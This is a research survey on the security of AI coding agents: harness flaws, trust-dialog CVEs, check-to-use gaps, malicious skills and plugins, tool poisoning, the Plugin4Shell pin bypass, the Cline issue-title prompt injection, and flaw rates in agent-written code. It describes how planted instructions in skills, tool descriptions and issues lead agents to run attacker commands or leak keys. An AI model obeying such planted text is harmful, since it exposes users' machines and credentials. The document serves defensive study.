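On the full OpenClaw code as of June 2026, ClawAudit's new rules produced 3,473 warnings with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. A reviewer checked 25 from each set and judged three in each to be correct, a precision of 12%. A warning counted as correct if the code matched the rule's pattern, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The broadest rules, which produced a large share of the warnings, had no correct ones in the sample.

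The estimate is rough because it is based on only fifty warnings and one reviewer, but a developer using ClawAudit today should expect to discard most of its warnings. The recall figures are better evidence that harness flaws follow recognisable patterns than that a tool can now pick them out of a working codebase.

Some flaws have no distinctive code pattern for a tool to detect. For example, a list of forbidden items that omits a dangerous one looks the same in code as a complete list. With the added rules, Semgrep detected 37.5% of the advisories about incomplete lists and CodeQL detected 50%, which were among their weakest results. To do better, a tool would need information about what the list should contain.

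Zhang and colleagues tested only OpenClaw. They expect many of their rules to work on similar agents, since the boundaries are the same, but have not shown it. There is separate evidence that the major coding agents have harness flaws too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, which had a category for coding agents. The rules excluded attacks that only made the model misbehave or that needed an unsafe mode. Contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, though the vendors already knew about some of them.

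### Project files that take effect too early

When a developer starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, a dialog asks whether she trusts it. Until she answers, nothing in the folder should affect what the program does. Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point found several ways the folder's contents could affect the program before she answered (*Caught in the Hook*, 2026).

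The cause was a settings file that can be included in a project so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration when they download the code. Anyone who can change the project can therefore change how Claude Code behaves on other people's machines.

The first problem they reported, in July 2025, involved hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments. A project's hooks ran as soon as the developer accepted the dialog, even though its wording suggested that she could approve each command first. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

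The next flaw made the warning irrelevant, because a project could run commands before the user responded to it. Claude Code starts a tool server by running a command, and it normally asked permission before starting one that came with a project. But a project's settings file could approve the project's own servers in advance. When the researchers set up a fake server whose command opened the calculator, the calculator appeared on top of the unanswered trust dialog. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10 and lists version 1.0.111 as the fix.

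In CVE-2026-21852, the settings file could also change the internet address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model. The researchers routed the traffic through their own machine, at first just to study it, and saw that Claude Code was sending requests before they had answered the dialog. Each request contained the user's full API key, the secret that identifies her account to Anthropic, so a hostile project could have sent the key to an attacker without running any command.

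The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), rates this second CVE at 5.3, or medium, while Rashidi cites a score of 7.5. The higher score seems more accurate for a developer who works in a team, because Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that an attacker with a stolen key could access and delete files that the victim's colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. The record listed no known exploitation when MITRE published it in January 2026.

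Anthropic fixed both CVEs by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before it starts a project's tool servers or contacts the network. But there are other routes to the same fault. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes one in which plugins for Yarn, a tool that installs JavaScript libraries, could run a project's code before the developer answered the trust dialog. *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* (Crosley, 2026) discusses two more advisories about the dialog, from March and April 2026, each with a score of 7.7. In the March case, Claude Code read the project's settings before checking whether the project was trusted, and those settings could make the check pass.

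The fault keeps returning partly because so many things in a project can cause code to run. Datadog Security Labs lists hooks, skills, tool servers, editor tasks, environment variables and several others, and points out that an attacker needs only one of them while a reviewer has to find them all. A vendor that blocks them one at a time also has to find every one. Ignoring everything in the project until the developer has answered would be more reliable, because it would also cover features added later.

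Even that rule would protect only the first visit. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could all keep trusting a folder after its configuration had changed. A developer might approve a project, download a colleague's update months later, and run commands she never agreed to. Mindgard, a security company, recommends tying approval to the content that will run, so that the tool asks again when that content changes.

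### Checks that go out of date

The stale approval is a slow version of a fault called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), in which a program checks that something is safe, the thing changes, and the program acts as if the check still held. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies this fault in agents when it occurs between one tool call and the next.

An agent that works in steps leaves plenty of time for a file to change between a check and the action that depends on it. In the failing-test example, the agent may read a file, take time to produce its next request, and then edit or run the file assuming it has not changed. In one of Lilienthal and Hong's test environments, this gap averaged 1.7 seconds, long enough for another program to replace a file. If the harness stops to ask for approval, the gap lasts as long as the person takes to answer.

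Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from 66 office-type tasks in banking, messaging, travel and document handling. In 56 of them, they judged that a later step depended on something that could change after the agent had looked at it. They gave the tasks to an agent running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and tried three defences:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of risky plans from 55 to 53.
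- An automatic monitor looked for pairs of tool calls that could form a check and a dependent action. It recognised 14% of the risky sequences that the agent produced.
- Fusing such a pair into a single tool removed the model's thinking time between them and cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks, and the gap shrank by 95%. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with the 55 risky plans, which are 83% of the total. The most likely explanation is that it counts only what the monitor could detect, since 14% of 55 is about eight tasks, or 12% of 66. No attacker took part in the experiment, so the figures measure opportunities for attack, not successful attacks.

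The shorter gap between check and action is the more solid result. It follows an old remedy from operating systems, which makes the two a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Agents can combine two steps in one tool this way only when the second step is known in advance. An agent fixing a test can't do this, because it has to read the output before it can decide what to edit.

Faults of this kind also occur inside the harness, where the model's thinking time plays no part. In two of the four flaws that Cyera found in OpenClaw, the sandbox checked that a file was in a permitted place, but an attacker could redirect the operation before the sandbox read or wrote the file. Ten of the 446 advisories that Zhang and colleagues studied are in this class. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists a later one from June, in which a device could reconnect to OpenClaw with more authority than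 its owner intended to give it.

Web pages pose the same problem for agents that use a browser. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines pages that change after the agent has chosen what to click but before the click takes effect, so that the click does something else. Rashidi's survey reports that the study found this fault in ten open-source browser agents.

Rashidi also puts the two Claude Code CVEs in this family, as authorisation that a system checks once and then trusts forever. That description fits the stale folder approval better than the CVEs, in which Claude Code acted before the developer had made any decision. But the repair is similar. The harness should check permission at the moment it acts, for the exact file, command or address it is about to use.

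OpenClaw still had this problem after hundreds of advisories. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a review by the security company Trail of Bits, whose staff used AI to search for flaws and then checked the results themselves. They confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. A recurring problem was that OpenClaw's actions did not match what it had checked. Long-running tasks were particularly difficult because a user may withdraw a permission while an agent is still working under it. The project concluded that OpenClaw must apply the withdrawal to the task in progress as well as to the next one.

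## How do add-ons and shared configuration let attackers in?

An attacker who supplies an add-on may not need a bug in the harness, because the developer installs the add-on deliberately and the harness loads it as designed. Shared configuration works in much the same way, but it arrives with a project's code, so nobody has to install it.

| Item | What it contains | When it takes effect | What authority it gains |
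|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | Plain text about how to work on the project | Usually at the start of every session | Influence over all the model's requests |
| Skill | A SKILL.md file of instructions, often with scripts and reference documents | Its description at the start, the rest when a task seems to match | Influence over that task; its scripts run with the agent's permissions |
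| Tool server | A program, with descriptions of the tools it offers | When the harness connects to it | Influence through the descriptions; a server on the user's machine also has her rights |
| Plugin | A bundle of skills, tool server settings, hooks and scripts | At installation and after each update | Everything its parts can do |

The instruction file can be dangerous because the agent is supposed to follow it. It looks the least dangerous only because it contains no code and grants no permissions.

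A skill loads in stages, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. The agent first sees only a short description of each skill, then reads the full instructions when a task calls for them and runs the scripts only if it needs to. This saves space in the context window, but it lets the model decide when a skill takes effect. A skill can also list tools that the agent may use without asking. In Claude Code, this list does not restrict the skill to those tools, according to Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) in *Scanning the Harness*. The approvals lapse at the user's next message.

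A tool server can influence the model before the model uses any of the server's tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes how the harness copies the server's tool descriptions into the context window so the model can choose among the tools. Hiding instructions in one of these descriptions is called tool poisoning. A server's owner can also run it honestly until people rely on it and then change what it does, which security researchers call a rug pull.

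Plugins put all of this into one package. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published a common plugin format on 6 August 2026. Red Hat (2026), a software company, warns in its advice on Claude Code plugins that nothing in a plugin runs in a sandbox and that trust passes from part to part. A skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a tool server, even though the user agreed only to the installation.

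### What is different from an ordinary package

Developers have installed strangers' code for decades. Like a skill, a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript libraries, can run anything with the developer's rights, and it gets about as little vetting. *Agent Skills in the Wild* finds that the two differ mainly in how they load and what controls their behavior. A developer installs a package and its code specifies what it does, whereas the model decides when a skill is relevant and how to carry out its instructions.

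The larger change is that text without code can now do harm. In that study, 88.5% of the 31,132 skills had no scripts. A skill could contain an instruction to include the user's SSH keys in a summary. It would have no suspicious code, but an agent that followed it would copy the keys into the conversation.

Scanners built for code mostly miss such skills. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 78 malicious skills and 22 harmless ones. Conventional tools missed 89% to 100% of the threats in categories such as prompt injection and memory poisoning, though some categories were tiny, with only nine skills for memory poisoning. Having a language model read the whole skill worked much better. The paper reports that this method made no mistakes on the 100 skills. However, it also gives detection rates from 35% to 95% for four models, so the choice of model evidently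 matters a great deal, and these rates are hard to reconcile with a perfect score.

A user approves a skill once, based on its description, and the skill can then read files, fetch code and open network connections without asking again. Liu and colleagues call this a "consent gap". They cite a December 2025 demonstration by Cato CTRL, a security research group, which showed that a skill advertised as a GIF maker could download and run ransomware.

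### How readily agents follow a hostile skill

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often two agents would accept a harmful command from a skill file. They took 471 Linux attack commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library that security teams use to test their defences. Six language models each wrote an innocent-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required step before any other work.

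The researchers put one file at a time into a repository and asked the agent to build a simple web app. They tested Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Three small language models reviewed the transcripts and voted on whether each attack had succeeded. Across 5,629 completed runs, attacks succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs with Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% with Qwen Code. The lower figure in each range is based on the majority vote, and the higher one adds runs in which the agent's output plainly stated that it would run the command but two of the three models missed it.

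In these percentages, a run counted as a success even if the agent only said it would run the command. A separate check confirmed that the command was executed in one of 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this low number to their test environment, which restricted what agents could write and stopped each run after 120 seconds. They may be right, but they also say that in preliminary runs 120 seconds was long enough for both agents to start the command or decline it. The experiment is good evidence that the agents accepted the instruction, but weak evidence about how much damage would have followed.

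The set-up probably raised the rates. The harness approved every action automatically, whereas a developer with approval prompts turned on could have refused the command. The request also told the agent to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without stopping to ask. An agent given an ordinary request, such as fixing a failing test, might never open the skill file. Yang and colleagues nevertheless regard their figures as a lower bound, since a real attacker could use a better disguise. They tested only one task and one disguise, so the experiment can't show whether the set-up raised the rates by more than a better disguise would have.

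The Qwen Code figure is also less certain than it looks, because the three judges put the success rate at 94.8%, 72.3% and 22.4%. Qwen Code often mentioned the required step and then went on to the web app without clearly saying whether it would take that step. One researcher labelled 180 disputed Qwen transcripts without seeing the judges' votes, which led to an estimated success rate of 70.9%. This supports the majority vote, though it relies on one person's reading.

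The agents explicitly recognised an attack in only 2% of all runs, but keeping to its task gives an agent some protection even when it doesn't notice the threat. In another 74 runs, Qwen Code skipped the command because it had nothing to do with building a web app. That habit may explain why it accepted only 38.5% of the commands meant to send data off the machine, while Gemini CLI accepted 95.5%.

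The choice of model to write the descriptions made little difference. Llama 3 8B, which an attacker can run at home, did about as well as the commercial models.

### Careless add-ons

Most of the problems that surveys find in published add-ons look like carelessness, and the headline percentages often combine careless and malicious cases.

The most frequently cited survey of tool servers is by Hasan and colleagues, who scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* reports that they found conventional security flaws in 7.2% of the servers, and *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that they found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. Common flaws included failing to check input or verify callers' identities.

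The 5.5% is a poor guide to how many servers are hostile. It amounts to about 104 servers, but *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched four much larger registries and found suspicious tool descriptions in only 18 servers. Five of those seemed to be honest mistakes, where developers had mentioned another tool by name, apparently without realising that this might make the model pick the wrong tool. The two searches evidently used different definitions of a bad description.

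In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) connected to servers that anyone can reach over the internet and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, the usual standard for controlling access to online services. He also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands with no access controls. These tools are harder to justify than missing OAuth, since a server without OAuth may have another form of login or nothing worth protecting. Of the servers he had confirmed, 41.6% disappeared within three days.

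For skills, the best-known figure is that 26.1% contain a vulnerability. It comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild*, whose automated scanner examined skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code introduced them. The study divides the flagged skills by their most serious problem:

- 12.8% of all skills had only low-severity problems, such as asking for more permissions than they needed or relying on a library without fixing its version.
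- 8.1% had ambiguous ones, such as sending data to an outside address.
- 5.2% had patterns that the study considers likely to be malicious, such as hidden instructions or disguised code.

Even skills in the last group are not necessarily malware. The researchers read the 87 riskiest skills themselves and found clear signs of malice in 23. The scanner also flagged 67.4% of security tools, while the researchers put the true rate nearer 21.4%. Legitimate security tools are hard for the scanner to judge because they have to look for passwords and sensitive files.

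Other errors lead to undercounting. About 17% of the skills the researchers had listed were gone before they could analyse them, and marketplaces are more likely to remove malicious skills than harmless ones. The scanner found prompt injection in only 0.7% of skills, partly because it was not good at detecting this kind of attack.

Kapner and colleagues examined the configuration files of 2,660 agent set-ups in public GitHub repositories. (The "harness" in their title means these files, not the program around the model.) They found at least one of three exposures in 409 set-ups, or 15.4%. The most common, in 9.8% of set-ups, was a tool server listed without a version number, so the same file could later install different code. Among set-ups that used tool servers, about a quarter had this exposure. In 3.8% of all set-ups, a skill approved a broad range of tools in advance, and in 2.5%, the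 project's settings approved a broad range of commands in advance.

None of this shows an attack, or even necessarily a mistake. A team may want its agent to run any Python program, and a sandbox may limit what that program can do. Kapner and colleagues measured what the files declare, not what happens when an agent loads them. They also withdrew 62 findings about a file-search command that can start other programs. They had written both their scanner and a second program that checked it on the incorrect assumption that Claude Code automatically approves that use of the command.

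### Malicious add-ons

Confirmed malware is far rarer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. In *MalSkills* (2026), a scan of about 150,000 skills flagged 620, and reviewers with security experience confirmed 400 of them, which would be roughly 0.3% of the collection. Both counts are minimums, since no one read the skills that the scanners passed. Still, the difference from 26.1% is so large that anyone quoting a percentage of "vulnerable" skills should say which kind of problem it counts.

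Even a small share of malicious skills can matter in a public marketplace, because attackers can publish as many copies as they like. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats in the skill ecosystem, confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. It counted copies separately because attackers often republished a skill under a new name or author. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced most of them to a few large campaigns. The attackers mainly had the same goals as those behind ordinary malicious packages, such as stealing passwords and controlling the machine remotely. The number of malicious skills is therefore a poor measure of how many attackers there are or how inventive they are.

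Marketplace screening helps less than users might expect. *MalSkills* reports 400 skills, of which 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that say they run security checks.

### Plugin4Shell

A plugin can change after it has passed review. The usual protection is to pin it, which means recording the exact version a reviewer approved. Git, the program most projects use to track versions, identifies each version by a hash, a long string of characters calculated from its contents. Red Hat describes Claude Code plugins with no pin, where anyone who reinstalls gets whatever the author published last. Some marketplaces do pin plugins, but a flaw called Plugin4Shell defeated that protection.

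The security company AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and disclosed it to the vendors in June. Help Net Security reported in September that it affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned version but did not check that it had received that version. The first three were vulnerable because git also lets people name branches, which are lines of development whose contents can change. Bitbucket and privately run servers, unlike GitHub, allow branch names that look like hashes, so an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository there could supply other code while the pin appeared intact. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same result.

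Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so people who had installed a reviewed plugin months earlier could receive the substitute code without doing anything.

| Agent | Vendor's response by mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had not released a fix |
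| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product without a fix and advised users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent |

A marketplace cannot fix this flaw alone, because the missing check belongs in the agent. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would also have to control the plugin's repository, either by writing a popular plugin or by taking one over. AIR says that it wrote a plugin that reached more than 26,000 agents, and that it found 925 skills in active use that someone had hijacked from their original maintainers. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers, so it benefits if the danger looks large. But the flaw itself isn't in doubt, since two vendors patched it.

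### The tampered Cline package

In the Cline case, the compromised add-on was the coding agent itself. Cybersensus described the case as a prompt injection in an issue title. According to the maintainers' account in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the issue-sorting job they set up in December 2025 let Claude run shell commands.

The sorting job could read the repository and write to issues, but not change code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that jobs keep to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who ran code in the sorting job could leave altered files in the cache for the release job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline, to load. Limiting the sorting job's permissions didn't help, because the maintainers had not treated the cache as a trust boundary.

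The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*). In his tests on a copy of the repository, Claude followed the planted instruction every time. After several of his messages went unanswered, he published his findings on 9 February, and the maintainers removed the job within 30 minutes. They also tried to replace their publishing tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm. The npm page they checked afterwards showed no active tokens because it did not list the one that was still valid.

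The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that he had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and the maintainers replied that they had revoked every token. One token still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish Cline 2.3.0, which installed OpenClaw on the user's machine without asking. The package stayed up for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

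Despite that title, nobody has proved that the thief got in through an issue. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's release jobs from 31 January to 3 February, before he published anything. He calls the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in but says he can't be sure.

Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that he considered the overall impact of the attack low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the package did not start its gateway. However, the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware instead. Rizwan says the project has since removed the issue-sorting agent and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It has also replaced its long-lived npm token with a system that ties each release to its source code.

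### Package names that a model invents

An attacker can also exploit package names that a model makes up. A language model generates library names the same way it generates other text, so it sometimes produces a plausible name for a library that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and the agent tries something else. But anyone can register an unused name on a public registry such as npm. If an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs with the developer's permissions.

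This resembles typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of popular package names to catch people who mistype them. Here the model makes the mistake, and the attack works only if models repeat an invented name often enough for someone to predict it. The mistake is more dangerous with a coding agent than with a chatbot, because a person who gets a suggestion from a chatbot still has to install the package and may look it up first. In the failing-test example, the agent might see an error about a missing library, guess the package's name and install it in the next step.

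The surveys above don't measure how common this is. *Agent Skills in the Wild* looked for 14 patterns, none of which covers packages that don't exist, and Kapner and colleagues checked only whether a tool server's version was fixed. Pinning a version wouldn't help, because the pinned package would be the attacker's own. Confirming that a package exists isn't enough either, since the attacker has already created it. A list of approved packages would stop the installation, but a person would have to approve anything new the agent needs.

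## How does security change when agents write the code?

An agent can put a flaw into a program without any attacker's help. In the failing-test example, the developer shares a fix that a model wrote, and if the fix is insecure, so is everyone's copy of the project. The number of flaws that reach users depends on how often the author makes mistakes, how much code the author produces and how much of it anyone checks:

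flaws released = lines written × flaws per line × share of flaws that reviewers miss

Agents can increase the number of flaws that reach users even if their code has fewer flaws per line, because the team produces more code. As an invented example, suppose a team writes 100,000 lines a year with 0.5 flaws per 1,000 lines. If reviewers catch 40% of the 50 flaws, 30 reach users. With agents, the team writes 250,000 lines with 0.4 flaws per 1,000, which makes 100 flaws. If reviewers still catch 40%, 60 reach users. If they have to skim and catch only 20%, 80 do.

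If a team doubles its output and review stays equally good, the team has to halve its flaw rate to keep the total number of flaws from rising. Most of the research measures only the flaw rate, and the results conflict.

### Flaw rates in real projects

The worst figure for agents comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which studied almost 18,000 coding sessions whose users agreed to publish their logs. The paper ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after every commit (a saved set of changes) and counted the new warnings in the changed files. When an agent had written at least 99% of the code, which the paper calls vibe coding, commits introduced 0.47 warnings per 1,000 added lines. That was about 3.8 times the rate when people had written all of the code, which was 0.12.

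Commits that people and agents wrote together had a rate of 0.15, barely above the human one. If agents simply wrote worse code, these mixed commits should have had a clearly higher rate too. People may catch the problems when they work on the code too, or they may hand whole tasks to agents mainly in projects where they care less about security. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

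The human-only rate may also be too low. The rate across all commits is 0.13. If that is an average over added lines, vibe-coded commits contributed at most about 6% of those lines, even though 41% of the sessions were vibe coding. The human-only commits must then contain a very large number of lines. Some may include copied libraries or generated files, which would add many lines and few warnings.

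In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found nearly the opposite in pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. He compared five commercial agents with human contributors, searching the added Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code for eight kinds of risky pattern. About 0.9% of the agents' pull requests contained what looked like a password or key written into the code, against 2.2% of the human ones (an odds ratio of 0.39, where 1 means equally common in both groups). Code that runs text as a program appeared in 0.2% of the agents' pull requests and 0.8% of the human ones (an odds ratio of 0.25). No pattern was clearly more common in the agents' pull requests.

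At least one risky pattern appeared in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 4.6% of people's and 9.5% of Claude Code's. But Claude Code's typical pull request changed 495 lines and a person's changed 52, so Claude Code had many more chances to include a risky pattern. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) looked for bugs of every kind, not just security flaws. They searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents, then studied three agents: Claude Code, OpenHands and Aider. For each bug that a person fixed, they checked who had made the previous change to the same file. The agents' commits preceded bug fixes only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as expected from their share of all commits in the project. Developers also reverted (undid) Claude Code's and Aider's commits less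 often than human ones, but reverted OpenHands' more often.

This comparison provides no evidence that agents cause more defects, but it counts only bugs that people fixed, so it leaves out any bug that one agent introduced and another repaired. More than half of Claude Code's commits contained words associated with bug fixes, so the comparison could be missing many bugs.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares AI code with human code of similar size from the same repositories. Developers had labelled the AI code as such in a comment, most often crediting ChatGPT, and the human code was written before the first sign of AI use. The scanner CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 and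 0.52.

| Study | What it counts | Comparison group | AI code against human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | New Semgrep warnings per 1,000 added lines | Commits in which people wrote all the code | 0.47 against 0.12 |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a given risky pattern | Human pull requests in repositories that agents also worked on | 0.9% against 2.2% for passwords and keys |
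| Khosravani and Mockus | Human bug fixes that follow an agent's change to the same file | The agent's share of all commits in the project | 0.33 to 0.56 times the expected number |
| Mao and colleagues | CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | Older code from the same repositories | 10.04 against 13.56, and equal for high-risk alerts |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies used scanners that look for different things. CodeQL's alert rate for human code is more than a hundred times Semgrep's. About half of the CodeQL alerts flagged unused or ineffective code, which is untidy but seldom dangerous.

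In SWE-chat, one Semgrep rule produced 33% of the new warnings. It flags automated GitHub jobs that load someone else's code by a label whose owner can later point it at different code, much like the unpinned plugins described earlier. Another 13% came from JavaScript code that builds file paths without sanitizing the input. Kraishan didn't scan the files that define GitHub jobs, and his rule for file paths covered only calls that open a file. He had narrowed that rule because an earlier version flagged ordinary import statements as flaws, inflating the count about 150-fold. The two studies therefore mostly counted different flaws, so both could be right.

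The two studies also cover different mixes of agents. Claude Code accounts for about 69% of the SWE-chat sessions but only 241 of the roughly 7,700 agent pull requests that Kraishan scanned. More than half of those pull requests came from Codex. Claude Code was the only agent that did worse than people in Kraishan's data, so the two studies conflict less about Claude Code than about agents in general.

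The two studies also cover different projects. Those in Kraishan's study had more than 100 stars on GitHub (a rough sign of popularity), so they probably had maintainers who read contributions. The SWE-chat sessions come from early adopters of a logging tool, and about 16% are from the toolmaker's own repository. Neither study assigned tasks at random, so an agent's record partly reflects the tasks people chose to give it.

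Everyone who studies this has trouble identifying which code agents wrote. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits in one snapshot by combining several methods, but a search for its bot account alone found only 3.3% of them. A census of pull requests misses 79% of the repositories whose commits show that Claude Code was used. Researchers who overlook an agent's code usually count it as human, which tends to make agent and human code look more alike. SWE-chat is strongest on attribution because its logs record which lines the agent wrote.

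Given these limits, 3.8 is unreliable as a general ratio of agents' flaws to people's. It is better evidence about what happens when people leave all the writing to an agent, but even then it depends heavily on two scanner rules.

### Tests that give agents and people the same task

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) controlled for differences between projects by comparing the fixes that models and developers wrote for the same GitHub issues. They ran three scanners, considered only patches where at least two scanners warned about the same file, and then checked the warnings by hand.

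Across more than 20,000 issues, the older open model Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities, while the developers introduced 12. On a smaller set of 2,294 issues, GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers introduced two, too few to show a difference. The agent OpenHands, running a 2024 Claude model, introduced 44 on the smaller set, but 35 of them were in three issues, so an average would hide how unevenly they were distributed.

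The developers had an advantage in this comparison because their fixes had already passed review and the models' had not. The test measures agents' code before review, so its results are the relevant ones for a team that merges the code unread.

In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give agents coding tasks in which a human programmer is known to have made a security mistake. They traced nearly 5,000 recorded vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects to the commits that introduced them, then kept 105 after discarding cases they couldn't confirm or that made poor tests. For each task, the agent receives the project as it stood just before that commit and a description of the feature the programmer was adding.

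The project's tests check whether the agent's code works, and a program that triggers the original vulnerability checks whether the agent has repeated it. Semgrep looks for new problems. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of the tasks.

The original programmers would score zero on this benchmark, because it contains only tasks on which they introduced a vulnerability. The agents' low score therefore shows that they often fail where people have failed before, but not that they fail more often than people do. The remaining 76.2% includes not only vulnerable code but also code that didn't work and code that Semgrep only flagged as suspicious. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) presents another benchmark built on real projects, which better separates broken code from insecure code. More than 70% of the agent code that worked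 had exploitable vulnerabilities.

Results for newer models are sparse. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 68% of the security checks, while six models passed only 50% to 53%. The average pass rate for more than 100 models over four years is 56%, and Veracode says it hasn't changed. The company sells security testing, so it has an interest in the problem looking persistent. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 led the rankings by late October, but that failures remained frequent. These tests cover security tasks, so GPT-5.5's 32% failure rate doesn't mean that a third of all the code it writes is vulnerable.

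### Do agents learn from a flaw they have fixed?

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents avoid repeating a security flaw after getting feedback on it. It used 14 sequences of Python tasks, each starting with a task for which Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code had all written working but insecure code. The agents repaired the code 85.7% of the time after seeing which security tests had failed, without being told what the flaw was.

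Later, in a new session, the agents received another task prone to the same type of flaw. They introduced it in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier task, so the earlier repair had essentially no effect.

Agents did better when the original conversation stayed open. The flaw then appeared in 13.9% of runs on a variant of the same problem, compared with 36.7% for agents without the earlier repair. But this didn't help on a different problem with the same weakness, where the rates were 20.0% and 18.3%, respectively.

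The agents could have saved the lesson in their instruction files or memory, but none did unprompted. When asked, they wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases. The notes helped with variants of the original task, but nearly half depended on that task's function or field names.

Giving the agents all 218 secure-coding principles published by OWASP, a software security foundation, lowered the share of runs in which they repeated the flaw only from 27.5% to 24.2%. Rewriting the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand lowered it to 16.7%. The researchers' system, PRECEPT, automates this rewriting. It revises the principles based on an agent's own failures and keeps a revision only if it helps in new runs. With PRECEPT, agents repeated the flaw in 11.5% of runs.

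All three agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.6, so the results are weak evidence of how Codex or Claude Code perform with the models their vendors supply. The researchers also chose starting tasks that the agents failed most often, so 27% is a poor estimate for everyday work. The paper says reviewers expect a developer to avoid a flaw after someone has pointed it out, but it has no human comparison to measure how often developers do.

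### More code and less reading

The second factor, volume, is much easier to observe. Agents already draft more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests. In SWE-chat, vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to more than 50% in recent months. Agents' commits may also be larger. In a small sample studied by Khosravani and Mockus, the typical OpenHands commit added 52 lines, while the typical human commit in the same projects added 28.

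Suppose a firm uses AI to double its number of pull requests, and people still revert the same share of them. The number of reverts would then double, and so would the number of security flaws if they follow the same pattern.

Reverts are also a weak measure of security, because someone has to notice a problem before undoing a change. An insecure program can pass all its tests and work normally for years. If people read less of the code, they may revert less of it for that reason alone.

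Problems can also appear too late for a short study to catch. Mao and colleagues found little difference in follow-up work in the first week after a commit, but over 30 and 90 days the AI code needed more changes from more people. A small share of the commits accounted for most of the extra work.

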